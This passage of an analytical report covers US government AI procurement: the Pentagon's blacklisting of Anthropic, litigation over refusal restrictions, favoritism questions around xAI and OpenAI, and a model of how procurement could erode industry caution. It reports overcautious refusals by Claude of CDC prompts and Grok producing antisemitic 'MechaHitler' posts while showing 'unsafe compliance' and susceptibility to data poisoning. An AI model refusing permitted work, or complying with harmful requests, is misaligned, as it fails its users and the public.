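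Henderson's objection seems right about the consequences of the ruling. Software suppliers routinely limit what customers may do with their products, and few people would call that a supply chain risk. The requirements that an exclusion be necessary and that no milder alternative exist still restrain the Pentagon, but only if judges examine its reasons closely. The majority said that national security judgments deserve more deference.

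The judges also interpreted the facts differently. Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude, and wrote that these restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Lin discussed one such case from 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied.

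Katsas and Lin disagreed similarly over Anthropic's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. In Katsas's view, the episode left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. Lin stressed that Amodei had told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

Lin looked for evidence that Anthropic might commit sabotage, while the majority asked whether the Pentagon had reasonable grounds for doubt, which are much easier to show. At the May hearing, Katsas said that "the model is still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both remarks are fair, but they apply to every developer's models. In the ruling, the majority wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down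 and cause a military operation to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The two courts contradict each other most directly on free speech. Katsas held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He also held that officials had notified the company promptly and given it a fair chance to respond. Lin had found that the California measures violated due process because Anthropic got no such chance beforehand.

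AFPI, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the Pentagon's side. It argues that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but can't keep a "private veto" over lawful operations once it is part of military systems. Michael's account of a December 4 meeting supports this concern. He said Anthropic's leaders told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. No commander would want to do that in an emergency. This concern is a reason to refuse the contract, but it doesn't explain why the State Department had to stop using Claude.

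On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to rehear it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch.

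### What the ban covers

Both rulings stand for now because they concern different orders. Lin's ruling lets civilian agencies use Claude again, while the D.C. Circuit's ruling keeps the Pentagon and its contractors from using it in the department's information systems.

The legal ban is much narrower than the one Hegseth announced. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for commercial work and for other federal agencies under the section 3252 designation. The department said they could even use it under a general license to write software for a military system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to.

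Companies may still decide that this is too risky. After the D.C. Circuit ruled, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that sells mainly to the Pentagon has little to gain by keeping Claude if a competing model does the same job. Secondary exclusion can therefore spread further than any order requires, and a later court victory won't necessarily reverse it.

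### How the terms spread

Hegseth's January directive covers only the Pentagon's contracts. GSA's draft AI clause of March 2026, 552.239-7001, would have applied a similar rule to its supplier catalogue. The clause, on the "basic safeguarding" of AI systems, would have given the government a broad license to use a supplier's AI and let the government's terms override the supplier's own policies. A developer that wanted to sell an office chatbot through the catalogue would have faced much the same choice as Anthropic, even if it had never dealt with the Pentagon.

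The draft went further than the Pentagon's term by banning refusals based on a developer's own policies. Such a ban affects how the developer trains a model, whereas a license sets what a customer may do with it. For example, a government laboratory's request for help with a pathogen might be lawful, but a developer could have good reasons to make its general model refuse such requests.

GSA dropped the broad license in its June revision, a significant retreat. Suppliers in the catalogue would no longer have to grant one just to sell an ordinary AI product, though agencies can still negotiate for one when they need it.

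The White House budget office's memo M-26-04, issued in December 2025, sets out "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that agencies buy. Their answers to factual questions should be truthful and indicate any uncertainty. The models should also be politically neutral, which means developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Agencies must obtain a document describing the model, the vendor's acceptable use policy, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers.

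The memo therefore asks vendors to disclose their usage restrictions, whereas Hegseth's directive tells them to drop those restrictions. The memo's paperwork could help safety a little, since developers often describe a model's risks and test results in the same documents as its usage restrictions. But the memo sets no minimum standard for security or dangerous capabilities, so a careless developer could comply by filling in the forms well.

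Hegseth's Department of War strategy also has a neutrality rule, which excludes models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. The strategy gave the department's AI office 90 days to develop benchmarks for "model objectivity", which were to become a primary criterion for buying models. A published benchmark that every developer has to take would leave little room for favoritism, unlike a decision based on an official's impression that a model is "woke".

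Neutrality rules can also affect safety training. According to Katsas's opinion, Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. An official could see those principles as a safeguard against misuse or as an ideology. The president had already called the company "woke" in a dispute about weapons and surveillance, which suggests that officials might not distinguish between the two.

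### Which kind of caution cost Anthropic its business

Anthropic lost business because of its usage restrictions. Both courts accept that it would have kept working with the Pentagon on some terms, and that the conflict began when it refused to drop the last two restrictions. But the restrictions had not always been disqualifying. The Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic in July 2025, under the same administration, when the same two uses were forbidden.

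That award also counts against the simplest account of favoritism, that weak political ties alone kept Anthropic out. Amodei told his staff in February that the Pentagon disfavored the company partly because it had not supported Trump. If he was right, Anthropic had still won an agreement as large as its three rivals' the previous summer. Political distance may have mattered more once the company and the Pentagon were in dispute.

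The award is limited evidence because a buyer may tolerate restrictions in an early agreement that it wouldn't accept in a system for the whole department, especially if it comes to depend on one supplier for classified work. The Pentagon demanded the lawful-use term when it was planning a much larger deployment on GenAI.mil. That plan could have changed its preferences even if its attitude toward Anthropic stayed the same.

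On the most plausible reading of the record, Anthropic's refusal triggered the break and its public defiance made the response much harsher. Hegseth had threatened the designation over the contract term alone, which fits the D.C. Circuit's account. But a dispute over two military uses doesn't explain a government-wide ban, a legally baseless order to private companies, or talk of a "more patriotic" supplier. If this reading is right, a developer that quietly declined the term might have lost only its Pentagon contract.

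There is much less evidence that officials punished safety practices. Lin's account doesn't show them objecting to Anthropic's testing, security or incident reporting. The security reviews had helped the company win government work, since it couldn't have supported classified projects without a clearance.

The government sought Anthropic's help after banning it. In April the company announced that it would offer its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work, and it briefed senior officials before anyone outside the company could use the model. Later that month Amodei had talks at the White House that Anthropic describes as "productive and constructive." Early briefings like these are a safety practice, and here they seem to have improved the company's standing. The officials may simply have wanted a powerful model, but Anthropic's careful handling of it evidently didn't deter them.

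The weapons restriction is harder to classify because Anthropic based it partly on what it knew about Claude's failures. The lawful-use clause could discourage developers from testing their models for autonomous weapons, since a company that finds its model unreliable will be more hesitant to sign than one that never ran the tests. But the clause doesn't require a developer to promise that its model is fit for every lawful purpose. A developer could sign, give the Pentagon its test results, and warn against using the model in weapons. This option reduces the pressure to stop testing, provided that officials treat a warning differently from a refusal.

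The D.C. Circuit's reasoning threatens safety practices more directly. Anthropic's two disputed restrictions on Claude Gov were contract terms, and Lin found that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. But Katsas relied on Anthropic's ability to build restrictions into the model itself. One of his examples of how Anthropic limits Claude was that it had disabled the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. He didn't say that this safeguard was a supply chain risk. But if a supplier's motive is irrelevant, it is hard to see why a safeguard that blocks a lawful government task would fall outside the definition of one.

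A developer worried about this could supply the government with a model that refuses fewer requests. That might be harmless, as when Anthropic fixed the problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or it might remove protections that matter if the model is stolen or an employee misuses it. So far, no developer in this case is known to have weakened a safeguard for this reason.

The ruling also gives officials more discretion over whom to punish. Every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and none can fully predict how its models will behave. If those facts are enough to justify doubt about a supplier, the Pentagon could make a similar case against most of the industry, and it might overlook refusals by a friendly developer's models.

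## Political ties and contracts at xAI and OpenAI

Accusations of favoritism in federal AI purchasing mainly concern two developers, xAI and OpenAI. xAI belongs to Elon Musk, who led the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE). OpenAI's president gave $25 million to a political group that supports Trump. The government also had reasons to want both companies' models, so the question for each award is whether the company would have won it with the same offer but no political connections.

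### xAI's late entry to the Pentagon's 2025 awards

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed an agreement with OpenAI on June 17, 2025. Agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on July 14, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards mega contracts to Musk-owned company, other firms*. Each had a $200 million ceiling. In its announcement, CDAO (2025) described the four companies as leading American developers and said it had used its own purchasing authority to move quickly. It did not explain how it had chosen them or what tests their models had passed. Jack Shanahan, who ran one of the offices that later became CDAO, told DefenseScoop that officials should have been more open about how they would examine the companies' own testing.

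That silence covers all four developers, but xAI's inclusion surprised people most. Mathews (2025) points out in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that the company was two years old and its chatbot, Grok, had praised Hitler days earlier. *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025) quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said the award "came out of nowhere" after officials had considered other companies for months. It adds that Musk had access to sensitive contracting data while he worked for the government. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time.

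During the Biden administration, CDAO had declined to pursue any use of Grok, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). People familiar with that decision said Grok's training data was hard to trace, its guardrails were weak, and xAI had done too little red teaming, which means attacking one's own model to find its flaws. These objections concerned xAI's safety practices, not its usage policy. xAI may have fixed some of the problems by July 2025, but CDAO mentioned no such improvement in its announcement.

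Favoritism explains this reversal well, because the same office changed its position on the same developer after the developer's owner joined the government. A change of policy could also explain it. The new leadership wanted AI quickly and cared less about the old standards for responsible AI, so it might have admitted any American company with a capable model.

The timing fits favoritism less well. By July 14 Musk had publicly fallen out with Trump over legislation, so an award that depended on the president's goodwill should have been in danger. However, officials may have picked xAI months before they signed, while Musk was still in government. Anthropic's award on the same day is stronger evidence against favoritism because it shows that a rival wasn't excluded, although a connection may still have helped xAI get selected.

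More than 400 pages of contract papers, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, also suggest that xAI received terms similar to those of the other developers. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes an information-sharing provision that appears in all four agreements, along with the same broad purpose of building prototypes for military use. The Pentagon seems to have worked from a common template. But it blacked out much of the text, so xAI could still have received better terms in its agreement or in a later amendment.

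### Grok's removal and return at GSA

On the day of the Pentagon award, xAI announced that civilian agencies could buy Grok through GSA. Landymore, a writer for Futurism, reported that GSA soon took xAI off its list of approved vendors because of the antisemitic posts, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". FedScoop found that a large reseller had also stopped listing Grok for federal agencies.

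The posts appeared after someone apparently added a line to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. FedScoop reported that the line told Grok to "not shy away" from certain claims and that xAI later removed it. Although a developer can fix such a fault in minutes, it reflects badly on xAI's safety practices, because proper testing would probably have caught it before millions of people saw the result.

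Josh Gruenbaum, who runs GSA's purchasing arm, then told his staff that Grok "needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH", according to an email WIRED obtained. The email is the closest thing to a record of political intervention in these awards. It shows that the White House wanted Grok reinstated, but not why. Officials there might have done the same for any major developer, but nobody can check because GSA hadn't dropped another one by then.

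After testing, the office of GSA's chief data officer cleared Grok 4 for use within the safety team's guidelines. FedScoop doesn't say when the tests took place. If they came after the email, the people judging the results knew which outcome the White House wanted.

xAI's price in the deal that GSA announced on September 25 was nominal, but so were its rivals' prices, and Meta gave its models away (Fortune, 2025), so the deal was not obviously generous to xAI. However, xAI's offer ran for 18 months, the longest of these deals, although GSA had said it kept them short so that no one model would dominate. The agreement also gave agencies an "upgrade path" to subscriptions that meet stricter federal security standards (GSA, 2025), which would bring xAI substantial revenue.

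Favoritism explains the email best, but it is a poor explanation for why GSA removed xAI or why the company got its price deal later than all its main rivals. The agency's staff also kept resisting. In early 2026, GSA officials were told to put xAI's logo on USAi, a platform where federal employees can try out AI models. They added the logo, but the platform still offered only models from Anthropic, Google and Meta. People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that safety concerns were the main reason.

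### The warnings before Grok's classified clearance

In February 2026 the Pentagon agreed to let xAI's models into classified systems. At least three groups of officials had raised concerns about Grok by then.

The National Security Agency (NSA) reviewed several language models in November 2024 and concluded that Grok had security problems that others, including Claude, did not. The review is classified, but people familiar with it told The Wall Street Journal that it discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The review presumably covered an older version of Grok, so it is weak evidence about the one the Pentagon cleared 15 months later.

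A team at GSA reached a similar view more recently. It wrote in a report that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without extra filters Grok was too ready to do what users asked. This may be consistent with the approval of Grok 4 in September, because the guidelines might require such filters. According to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting, the concerns reached the head of GSA, Ed Forst. People who had reviewed Grok in government also found it more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or biased material in the data a model learns from.

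Matthew Johnson's responsible AI team at the Pentagon sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. Johnson resigned in February. People familiar with the matter said he left partly because he felt that safety had become an afterthought, but he didn't confirm this when the Journal asked him.

Most of this account comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have disliked Musk. But offices with different jobs described related weaknesses, and the NSA did so before Trump's second term began. Gruenbaum and a Pentagon spokesman responded without addressing the specific findings. Gruenbaum said that GSA evaluates models rigorously and had followed its procedures, and the spokesman said the department was excited to work with xAI, which he called a "national champion".

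xAI had something else to offer, though. It accepted the lawful-use term while Anthropic was still refusing it. Officials hoped to use the xAI agreement, and a similar one they wanted with Google, to put pressure on Anthropic, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Daily Beast's *Elon Musk’s Pervy Racist Chatbot in Line to Be Used*. On this account the Pentagon needed a developer that would say yes, and Musk's friendships were beside the point. Grok also had at least one military talent. Officials found it good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games.

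Favoritism is a good explanation for why officials pressed ahead with Grok despite such specific warnings, and even though Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI strategist, did not consider it Claude's equal. It is a worse explanation for why they were also pursuing Google at the time. The need for leverage over Anthropic explains both, at least if officials thought they could manage Grok's weaknesses or didn't much care about them.

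That alternative would also be a safety concern, because it would mean the Pentagon selected developers based on usage restrictions and, in doing so, admitted the one whose safety practices its own staff had criticized most. Officials could have done this without being hostile to testing, simply by giving it less weight than the contract term.

By May the same standard covered far more companies. On May 1 the Pentagon announced classified agreements with eight: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. All of the agreements allow "lawful operational use", according to Warren (2026). The longer list makes xAI's clearance look less exceptional, but Reflection's inclusion is harder to explain because it had not yet released an AI model to the public. Warren asked Hegseth how the Pentagon had chosen Reflection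 and whether any official had discussed the award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Her question is not evidence that such talks took place. Favoritism would explain why the Pentagon chose a company without a public product, but not why it chose the other seven. Reflection may also have shown officials something privately.

### Few agencies used Grok

Getting approval did not bring xAI many government users. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) examined federal agencies' AI inventories for 2025. Of the more than 400 entries that named a vendor, 234 involved OpenAI's technology (including Microsoft products built on it), 33 involved Google's, 26 involved Claude and only three involved Grok.

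Those figures probably understate Grok's eventual share. It joined GSA's discount program only in late September 2025, so agencies had little time to adopt it before the year ended. Many entries left the vendor's name blank, and the inventories exclude the Pentagon, xAI's most important government customer. Still, the other evidence in the Reuters article also suggests weak demand for Grok. A source at the Pentagon said many staff preferred competing tools because Grok was "just not the best model out there". In April 2026 xAI lost a bid at the Department of Veterans Affairs because, according to a person familiar with the matter, the chatbot hadn't met the requirements. The monitoring firm Netskope found that only 2 in 1,000 of the corporate users it tracks used Grok, down from a peak of 5.

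Musk's allies had tried to create demand for Grok. DOGE told officials at the Department of Homeland Security to use it even though the department had not approved it. That xAI did not win more federal business despite these connections suggests that connections alone were not enough.

But low usage doesn't show that the earlier decisions were free of favoritism. A politically favored product that staff didn't want would also be approved quickly and then used little, much as Grok was. The usage figures are better evidence about the consequences of those decisions. Civilian buying has so far done little to help xAI grow at the expense of more careful developers, because employees could choose among several models and mostly chose others. Staff will have less choice in classified systems if the Pentagon assigns a particular model to a particular job.

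### OpenAI's donation and its classified deal

OpenAI's tie to the administration is a donation from Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, who gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., in the second half of 2025. That was about a quarter of the $102 million the group raised in those six months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026).

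Brockman told WIRED that developing AI well and making it benefit everyone was "the most important thing". In its report on the interview, Gizmodo says he wanted to encourage government support for AI at a time of bad press and considers himself apolitical. It adds that he and his wife made the gift together and gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that promotes AI.

The second donation makes it less likely that Brockman was mainly after contracts. Leading the Future set out to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). National rules on AI could be worth far more to OpenAI than an agreement capped at $200 million. A donor who gives to influence policy may still gain goodwill that helps with procurement, whether or not he asks for it. By October 2026, groups that favor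 AI safety had become major funders of the midterm campaigns, while Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter.

OpenAI also had a more traditional connection through Paul Nakasone, the former head of US Cyber Command, whom it recruited before winning a $3.5 million contract from that command. It did not answer when the journalist Jack Poulson asked what it had done to prevent a conflict of interest. Nakasone's knowledge of military cybersecurity would be useful to almost any AI developer, so hiring him is weak evidence of favoritism. But in studies of defense contracts, ties to former officers are associated with larger awards.

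If favoritism played a part in OpenAI's first Pentagon agreement, the Nakasone connection is a more likely explanation than Brockman's donation. The Pentagon signed the agreement on June 17, and Brockman donated after the start of July. OpenAI's commercial lead is also an obvious reason for an agency to approach it first.

The classified deal in February 2026 looks more suspicious. OpenAI announced it within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and its stated red lines were much like the ones Anthropic had just lost its government business for defending. Favoritism would explain why the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic.

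OpenAI had accepted the lawful-use term, so the difference in contract wording offers another explanation. OpenAI's talks with the Pentagon also began before the ban. On February 6, the two sides signed a document about expanding their agreement, and the day before the ban, Sam Altman told staff that they were discussing classified work. Favoritism does not easily explain talks that began while Anthropic was still a supplier in good standing, although the Pentagon may well have sped them up once it wanted a replacement.

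Warren has asked whether the Pentagon offered any other developer narrower language than it offered Anthropic. The answer would distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI got wording that Anthropic had requested but not received, an ordinary preference about contract terms could no longer explain the different treatment.

### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept obtained an expanded version of OpenAI's contract, labeled P00003, in which the Pentagon asks for a special model with "minimal refusal rates". *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a separate document from February 6, signed by both sides, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded P00003. It is unclear whether that version contained the clause on refusal rates.

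OpenAI denies that it did. Its spokesperson said the Pentagon proposed the language in an earlier draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The Pentagon also says the released paper was a draft.

There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the papers it received is labeled a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard that confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it. A Pentagon official then suggested there might be "stray voltage" between the released papers and the actual contract. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and a lawyer who hadn't negotiated the contract could easily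 have confirmed the wrong version. The public evidence doesn't show which account is correct.

Both accounts agree, however, that the Pentagon asked for the clause, since OpenAI itself says the department proposed it. Like GSA's draft ban on refusals, the clause concerns how the model behaves. A developer can reduce mistaken refusals without weakening its safeguards, so the clause isn't necessarily a request for less safety. But a contract that rewards few refusals, without also setting a target for refusing dangerous requests, gives the developer a reason to remove useful refusals too.

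If OpenAI's account is true, the episode is mildly encouraging, because OpenAI rejected a term that could have affected its safeguards, the Pentagon conceded, and OpenAI kept the Pentagon's business. If the signed contract contains the clause, OpenAI agreed to adapt its model to the buyer's wishes before anyone had punished Anthropic, so it can't have agreed out of fear of the same treatment.

### How the main developers compare

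The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the newest broad comparison of safety practices. It was published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Developer | Known political ties | Main federal awards | Safety grade | Lawful-use term |
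|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Poor relations; its chief executive said it had not supported Trump | Pentagon agreement up to $200 million (July 2025), since excluded; GSA deal at $1 | C+ (2.66) | Refused |
| OpenAI | President and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc.; recruited a former Cyber Command chief | Pentagon agreement up to $200 million (June 2025); classified deal (February 2026); GSA deal at $1 | C (2.28) | Accepted, with its own safeguards |
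| Google | – | Pentagon agreement up to $200 million (July 2025); classified deal (May 2026); GSA deal at $0.47 | C (2.01) | Accepted |
| Meta | – | Free models through GSA | D+ (1.32) | Not among the eight companies of May 2026 |
| xAI | Owner led DOGE and advised the president | Pentagon agreement up to $200 million (July 2025); classified deals (February and May 2026); GSA deal at $0.42 | F (0.65) | Accepted |

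Google and Meta have dashes because the accusations of favoritism have centered on other firms. Both still have political ties and lobby in Washington, as any company of their size does.

The overall grades are an imperfect measure of safety practices, because they also cover matters such as military use, positions on regulation and whether a company answered the institute's own survey. xAI didn't answer the survey, which probably lowered its grade. In the narrower category of risk assessment, which covers how developers test their models, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D-. xAI's poor result therefore doesn't depend on its politics or its military work. According to the Future of Life Institute, the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a release decision. They also criticized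 the leading companies, which have all weakened earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous.

### What five companies can and cannot show

The table is weak evidence that politically connected developers are less careful. The company with the closest ties to President Trump has the worst grade of the five, but if ties and caution were unrelated, this would still happen one time in five. The company with the worst relations also has the best grade, and both would happen together by chance only one time in 20. However, that figure carries little weight because nobody predicted the pattern in advance or ranked all five companies' ties. OpenAI also doesn't fit the pattern, since OpenAI's president is among Trump's largest donors and the company has the second-best grade.

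Even a real correlation between political ties and weak safeguards could come from one person's outlook. Musk marketed Grok as "unfiltered", and the dislike of restrictions behind that slogan could have produced both his politics and xAI's weak safeguards. Government contracts would then not have caused xAI's carelessness, though they could still help a careless company grow.

A single case can still disprove a general rule. OpenAI's grade shows that companies with strong political ties do not always have the weakest safety practices. An agency's leaders can also go ahead with a purchase despite warnings from the agency's own experts.

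The effect of these ties on any award remains unknown. A political push for xAI's return to GSA's list is well documented, and favoritism is at least as likely as any other explanation for that return. The lawful-use term and the quarrel with Anthropic could have led to xAI's classified clearance even without Musk. The case for favoritism toward OpenAI is weaker still, because the company had the most widely used product and had won its first Pentagon agreement before the donation. The government's files probably contain better evidence. Warren has asked for the Pentagon's messages with Musk and the full terms of all eight classified agreements. Evidence that officials required a test of one developer but waived it for another would be more informative than donation records.

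## How strong the pressure on developers could be

Even if favoritism decided some of these awards, it would affect the industry's safety only by changing how fast developers grow or how they behave. Federal contracts are still too small to change growth much. Losing private customers over a dispute with the government is a bigger threat. Developers have loosened usage restrictions to get government work, but there is little evidence that they have weakened their safety practices for the same reason.

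### The arithmetic of selection and adaptation

Suppose each developer has a score for caution, and the industry's average weights each score by the developer's share of the market. In 1970 the population geneticist George Price published an equation for how a trait changes in a population from one generation to the next. It works for firms too:

Δ*C* = Cov(*w*, *c*) + E(*w*Δ*c*)

The change in average caution equals the covariance between firms' growth and their caution (selection) plus the average change that firms make in their own caution (adaptation). A firm's caution score is *c*, and *w* is its growth relative to the whole market, so a firm that grows from 100 to 102 in a flat market has a *w* of 1.02. The covariance and the average (E) both weight firms by their starting market shares.

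In a hypothetical example, two developers with caution scores of 0.8 and 0.4 each earn 100, of which 95 comes from private customers. The other 5 comes from the government, which spends 10 in total.

| What happens | Revenue of the more cautious firm | Revenue of the less cautious firm | Average caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government splits its 10 evenly | 100 | 100 | 0.600 |
| Government splits it 7 to 3 for the less cautious firm | 98 | 102 | 0.596 |
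| Government excludes the cautious firm | 95 | 105 | 0.590 |
| The same, and a tenth of the cautious firm's private sales moves to its rival | 85.5 | 114.5 | 0.571 |
| Even split, but both firms lower their scores by 0.05 to stay eligible | 100 | 100 | 0.550 |

In the second row, the cautious firm has a *w* of 0.98 and a score 0.2 above average, while its rival has a *w* of 1.02 and a score 0.2 below average. Multiplying each firm's difference from the average *w* of 1 by its difference from the average score gives −0.004, so the covariance is also −0.004. A 7-to-3 split assumes a larger advantage than the evidence on donations suggests. If a connection raised the less cautious firm's chance of winning the whole 10 from 50% to 52%, the expected fall in average caution would be 0.0004.

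If politically connected developers were as careful as the others, the covariance would be zero. Even if they are less careful, the average doesn't keep falling every year. It stays at 0.596 as long as the government keeps splitting its money 7 to 3, unless the favored firm uses the extra revenue to build better models and take private customers too.

The largest fall in the table comes from adaptation, but only because the example assumes that both firms cut their caution by 0.05. The size of a real cut is unknown, as is the share of the business it would cover. If the firms made the same cut only in the models they sell to the government, which bring in 5% of their revenue, the average would fall by 0.0025. A firm can set different refusals for its government and public models, but it can't easily give them different levels of security if the same staff and computers handle both.

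### What the contracts are worth

The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or about $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Even if the Pentagon had spent the full amount, it would have supplied about 0.15% of that quarter's revenue.

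The agreement was larger relative to Anthropic's revenue when the company refused the Pentagon's terms in February. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that Anthropic was then on track for at least $18 billion in revenue for the year. $100 million would have been about 0.6% of that.

Anthropic's government contracts account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026). That share is low partly because of the ban. In March, Anthropic executives told a court they had expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector in 2026, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. That would have been roughly 3% of the revenue Kahn mentions. If government spending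 in the invented example were 1% of the market instead of 5%, excluding the cautious firm would lower average caution by only 0.002.

These shares could rise. Anthropic said that its public sector business quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and that it expected multiple billions of dollars from it within five years. Kahn puts total federal spending on technology at about $140 billion a year. If a tenth of that went to AI models, developers would be competing for $14 billion a year. The contracts also matter more to a small developer. An agreement worth $100 million a year would be a fifth of the revenue of a developer that earned $500 million a year.

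Anthropic gets far more money from some private sources than from the government. Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5% to 7% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. That is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Strictly enforcing its own rules could therefore cost Anthropic more than losing every government contract. Some outside experts think much of this use is distillation, in which a customer queries a model a huge number of times to train another one.

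Anthropic also rents computing power from SpaceX, which owns xAI. The payments could reach $3.1 billion a month, although either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. One month at that rate would be more than 15 times the ceiling of xAI's 2025 Pentagon agreement. Anthropic, which has the best safety grade, may therefore be doing more than the Pentagon to finance xAI, which has the worst.

### How much business Anthropic lost

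Secondary exclusion could cost a developer much more than losing the contract would. In the filings reported by The Standard, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". He expected the company to lose between 50% and 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. If "multiple billions" meant $3 billion, the loss would have been about a sixth of the revenue the company seemed likely to earn that year. The invented example, in which a tenth of private sales moves to a rival, is milder.

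Rao was estimating what might happen, and the specific cases in the filings involve much smaller amounts. One customer cut a contract from $10 million to $5 million because of the dispute, and another paused a $15 million contract. Talks worth about $180 million with financial companies ran into trouble. A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration switched to another model, which cost Anthropic an expected $100 million or more in future business. These cases add up to about $300 million, but most of that was money Anthropic hoped to earn.

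Anthropic's lawyer told the court about at least 100 requests to pause or cancel. In the filings, however, the company's commercial chief, Paul Smith, described more than 100 inquiries from customers expressing "deep fear, confusion and doubt", and customers with such worries may well stay.

By September, Anthropic was saying the designation had cost it billions in lost business, according to Reuters. The company is more guarded in its prospectus. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns of "significant reputational harm" however the lawsuits end, and says customers may delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra contractual protections.

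Anthropic's total revenue shows no obvious damage from the designation. Its run rate, which is current revenue projected over a full year, was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and had passed $19 billion by around the time of the designation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud*. It exceeded $30 billion a few weeks later. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, with more in the third quarter than in the first two combined. Growth slowed that quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but a company can't grow that fast for long anyway.

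The claim that Anthropic lost business is plausible despite its growth, but it is unproven because nobody knows how much the company would have sold without the dispute. A loss of $2 billion would be about 6% of its revenue for those nine months, and growth of this kind could easily hide it.

The dispute also brought Anthropic customers. Quartz's *After the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the AI startup sued* cites data from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that when OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, people uninstalled ChatGPT at almost four times the previous day's rate. Downloads of Claude rose 51% that weekend. Credit card records from about 28 million American consumers show a surge in new Claude subscribers in the weeks before Amodei's public refusal, when the standoff was already in the news. Anthropic said its paid consumer subscriptions had more than doubled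 in a few months.

But Quartz attributes most of Anthropic's growth to businesses rather than consumers, and The Decoder stresses the role of its coding tool, Claude Code. The number of customers paying at least $1 million a year passed 1,000 that spring, after more than doubling since February, and was close to 2,000 by October. Most of these companies were probably buying a good product, not expressing an opinion about autonomous weapons. The dispute may have helped Anthropic with consumers and hurt it with cautious corporate lawyers, and the net effect could be positive or negative.

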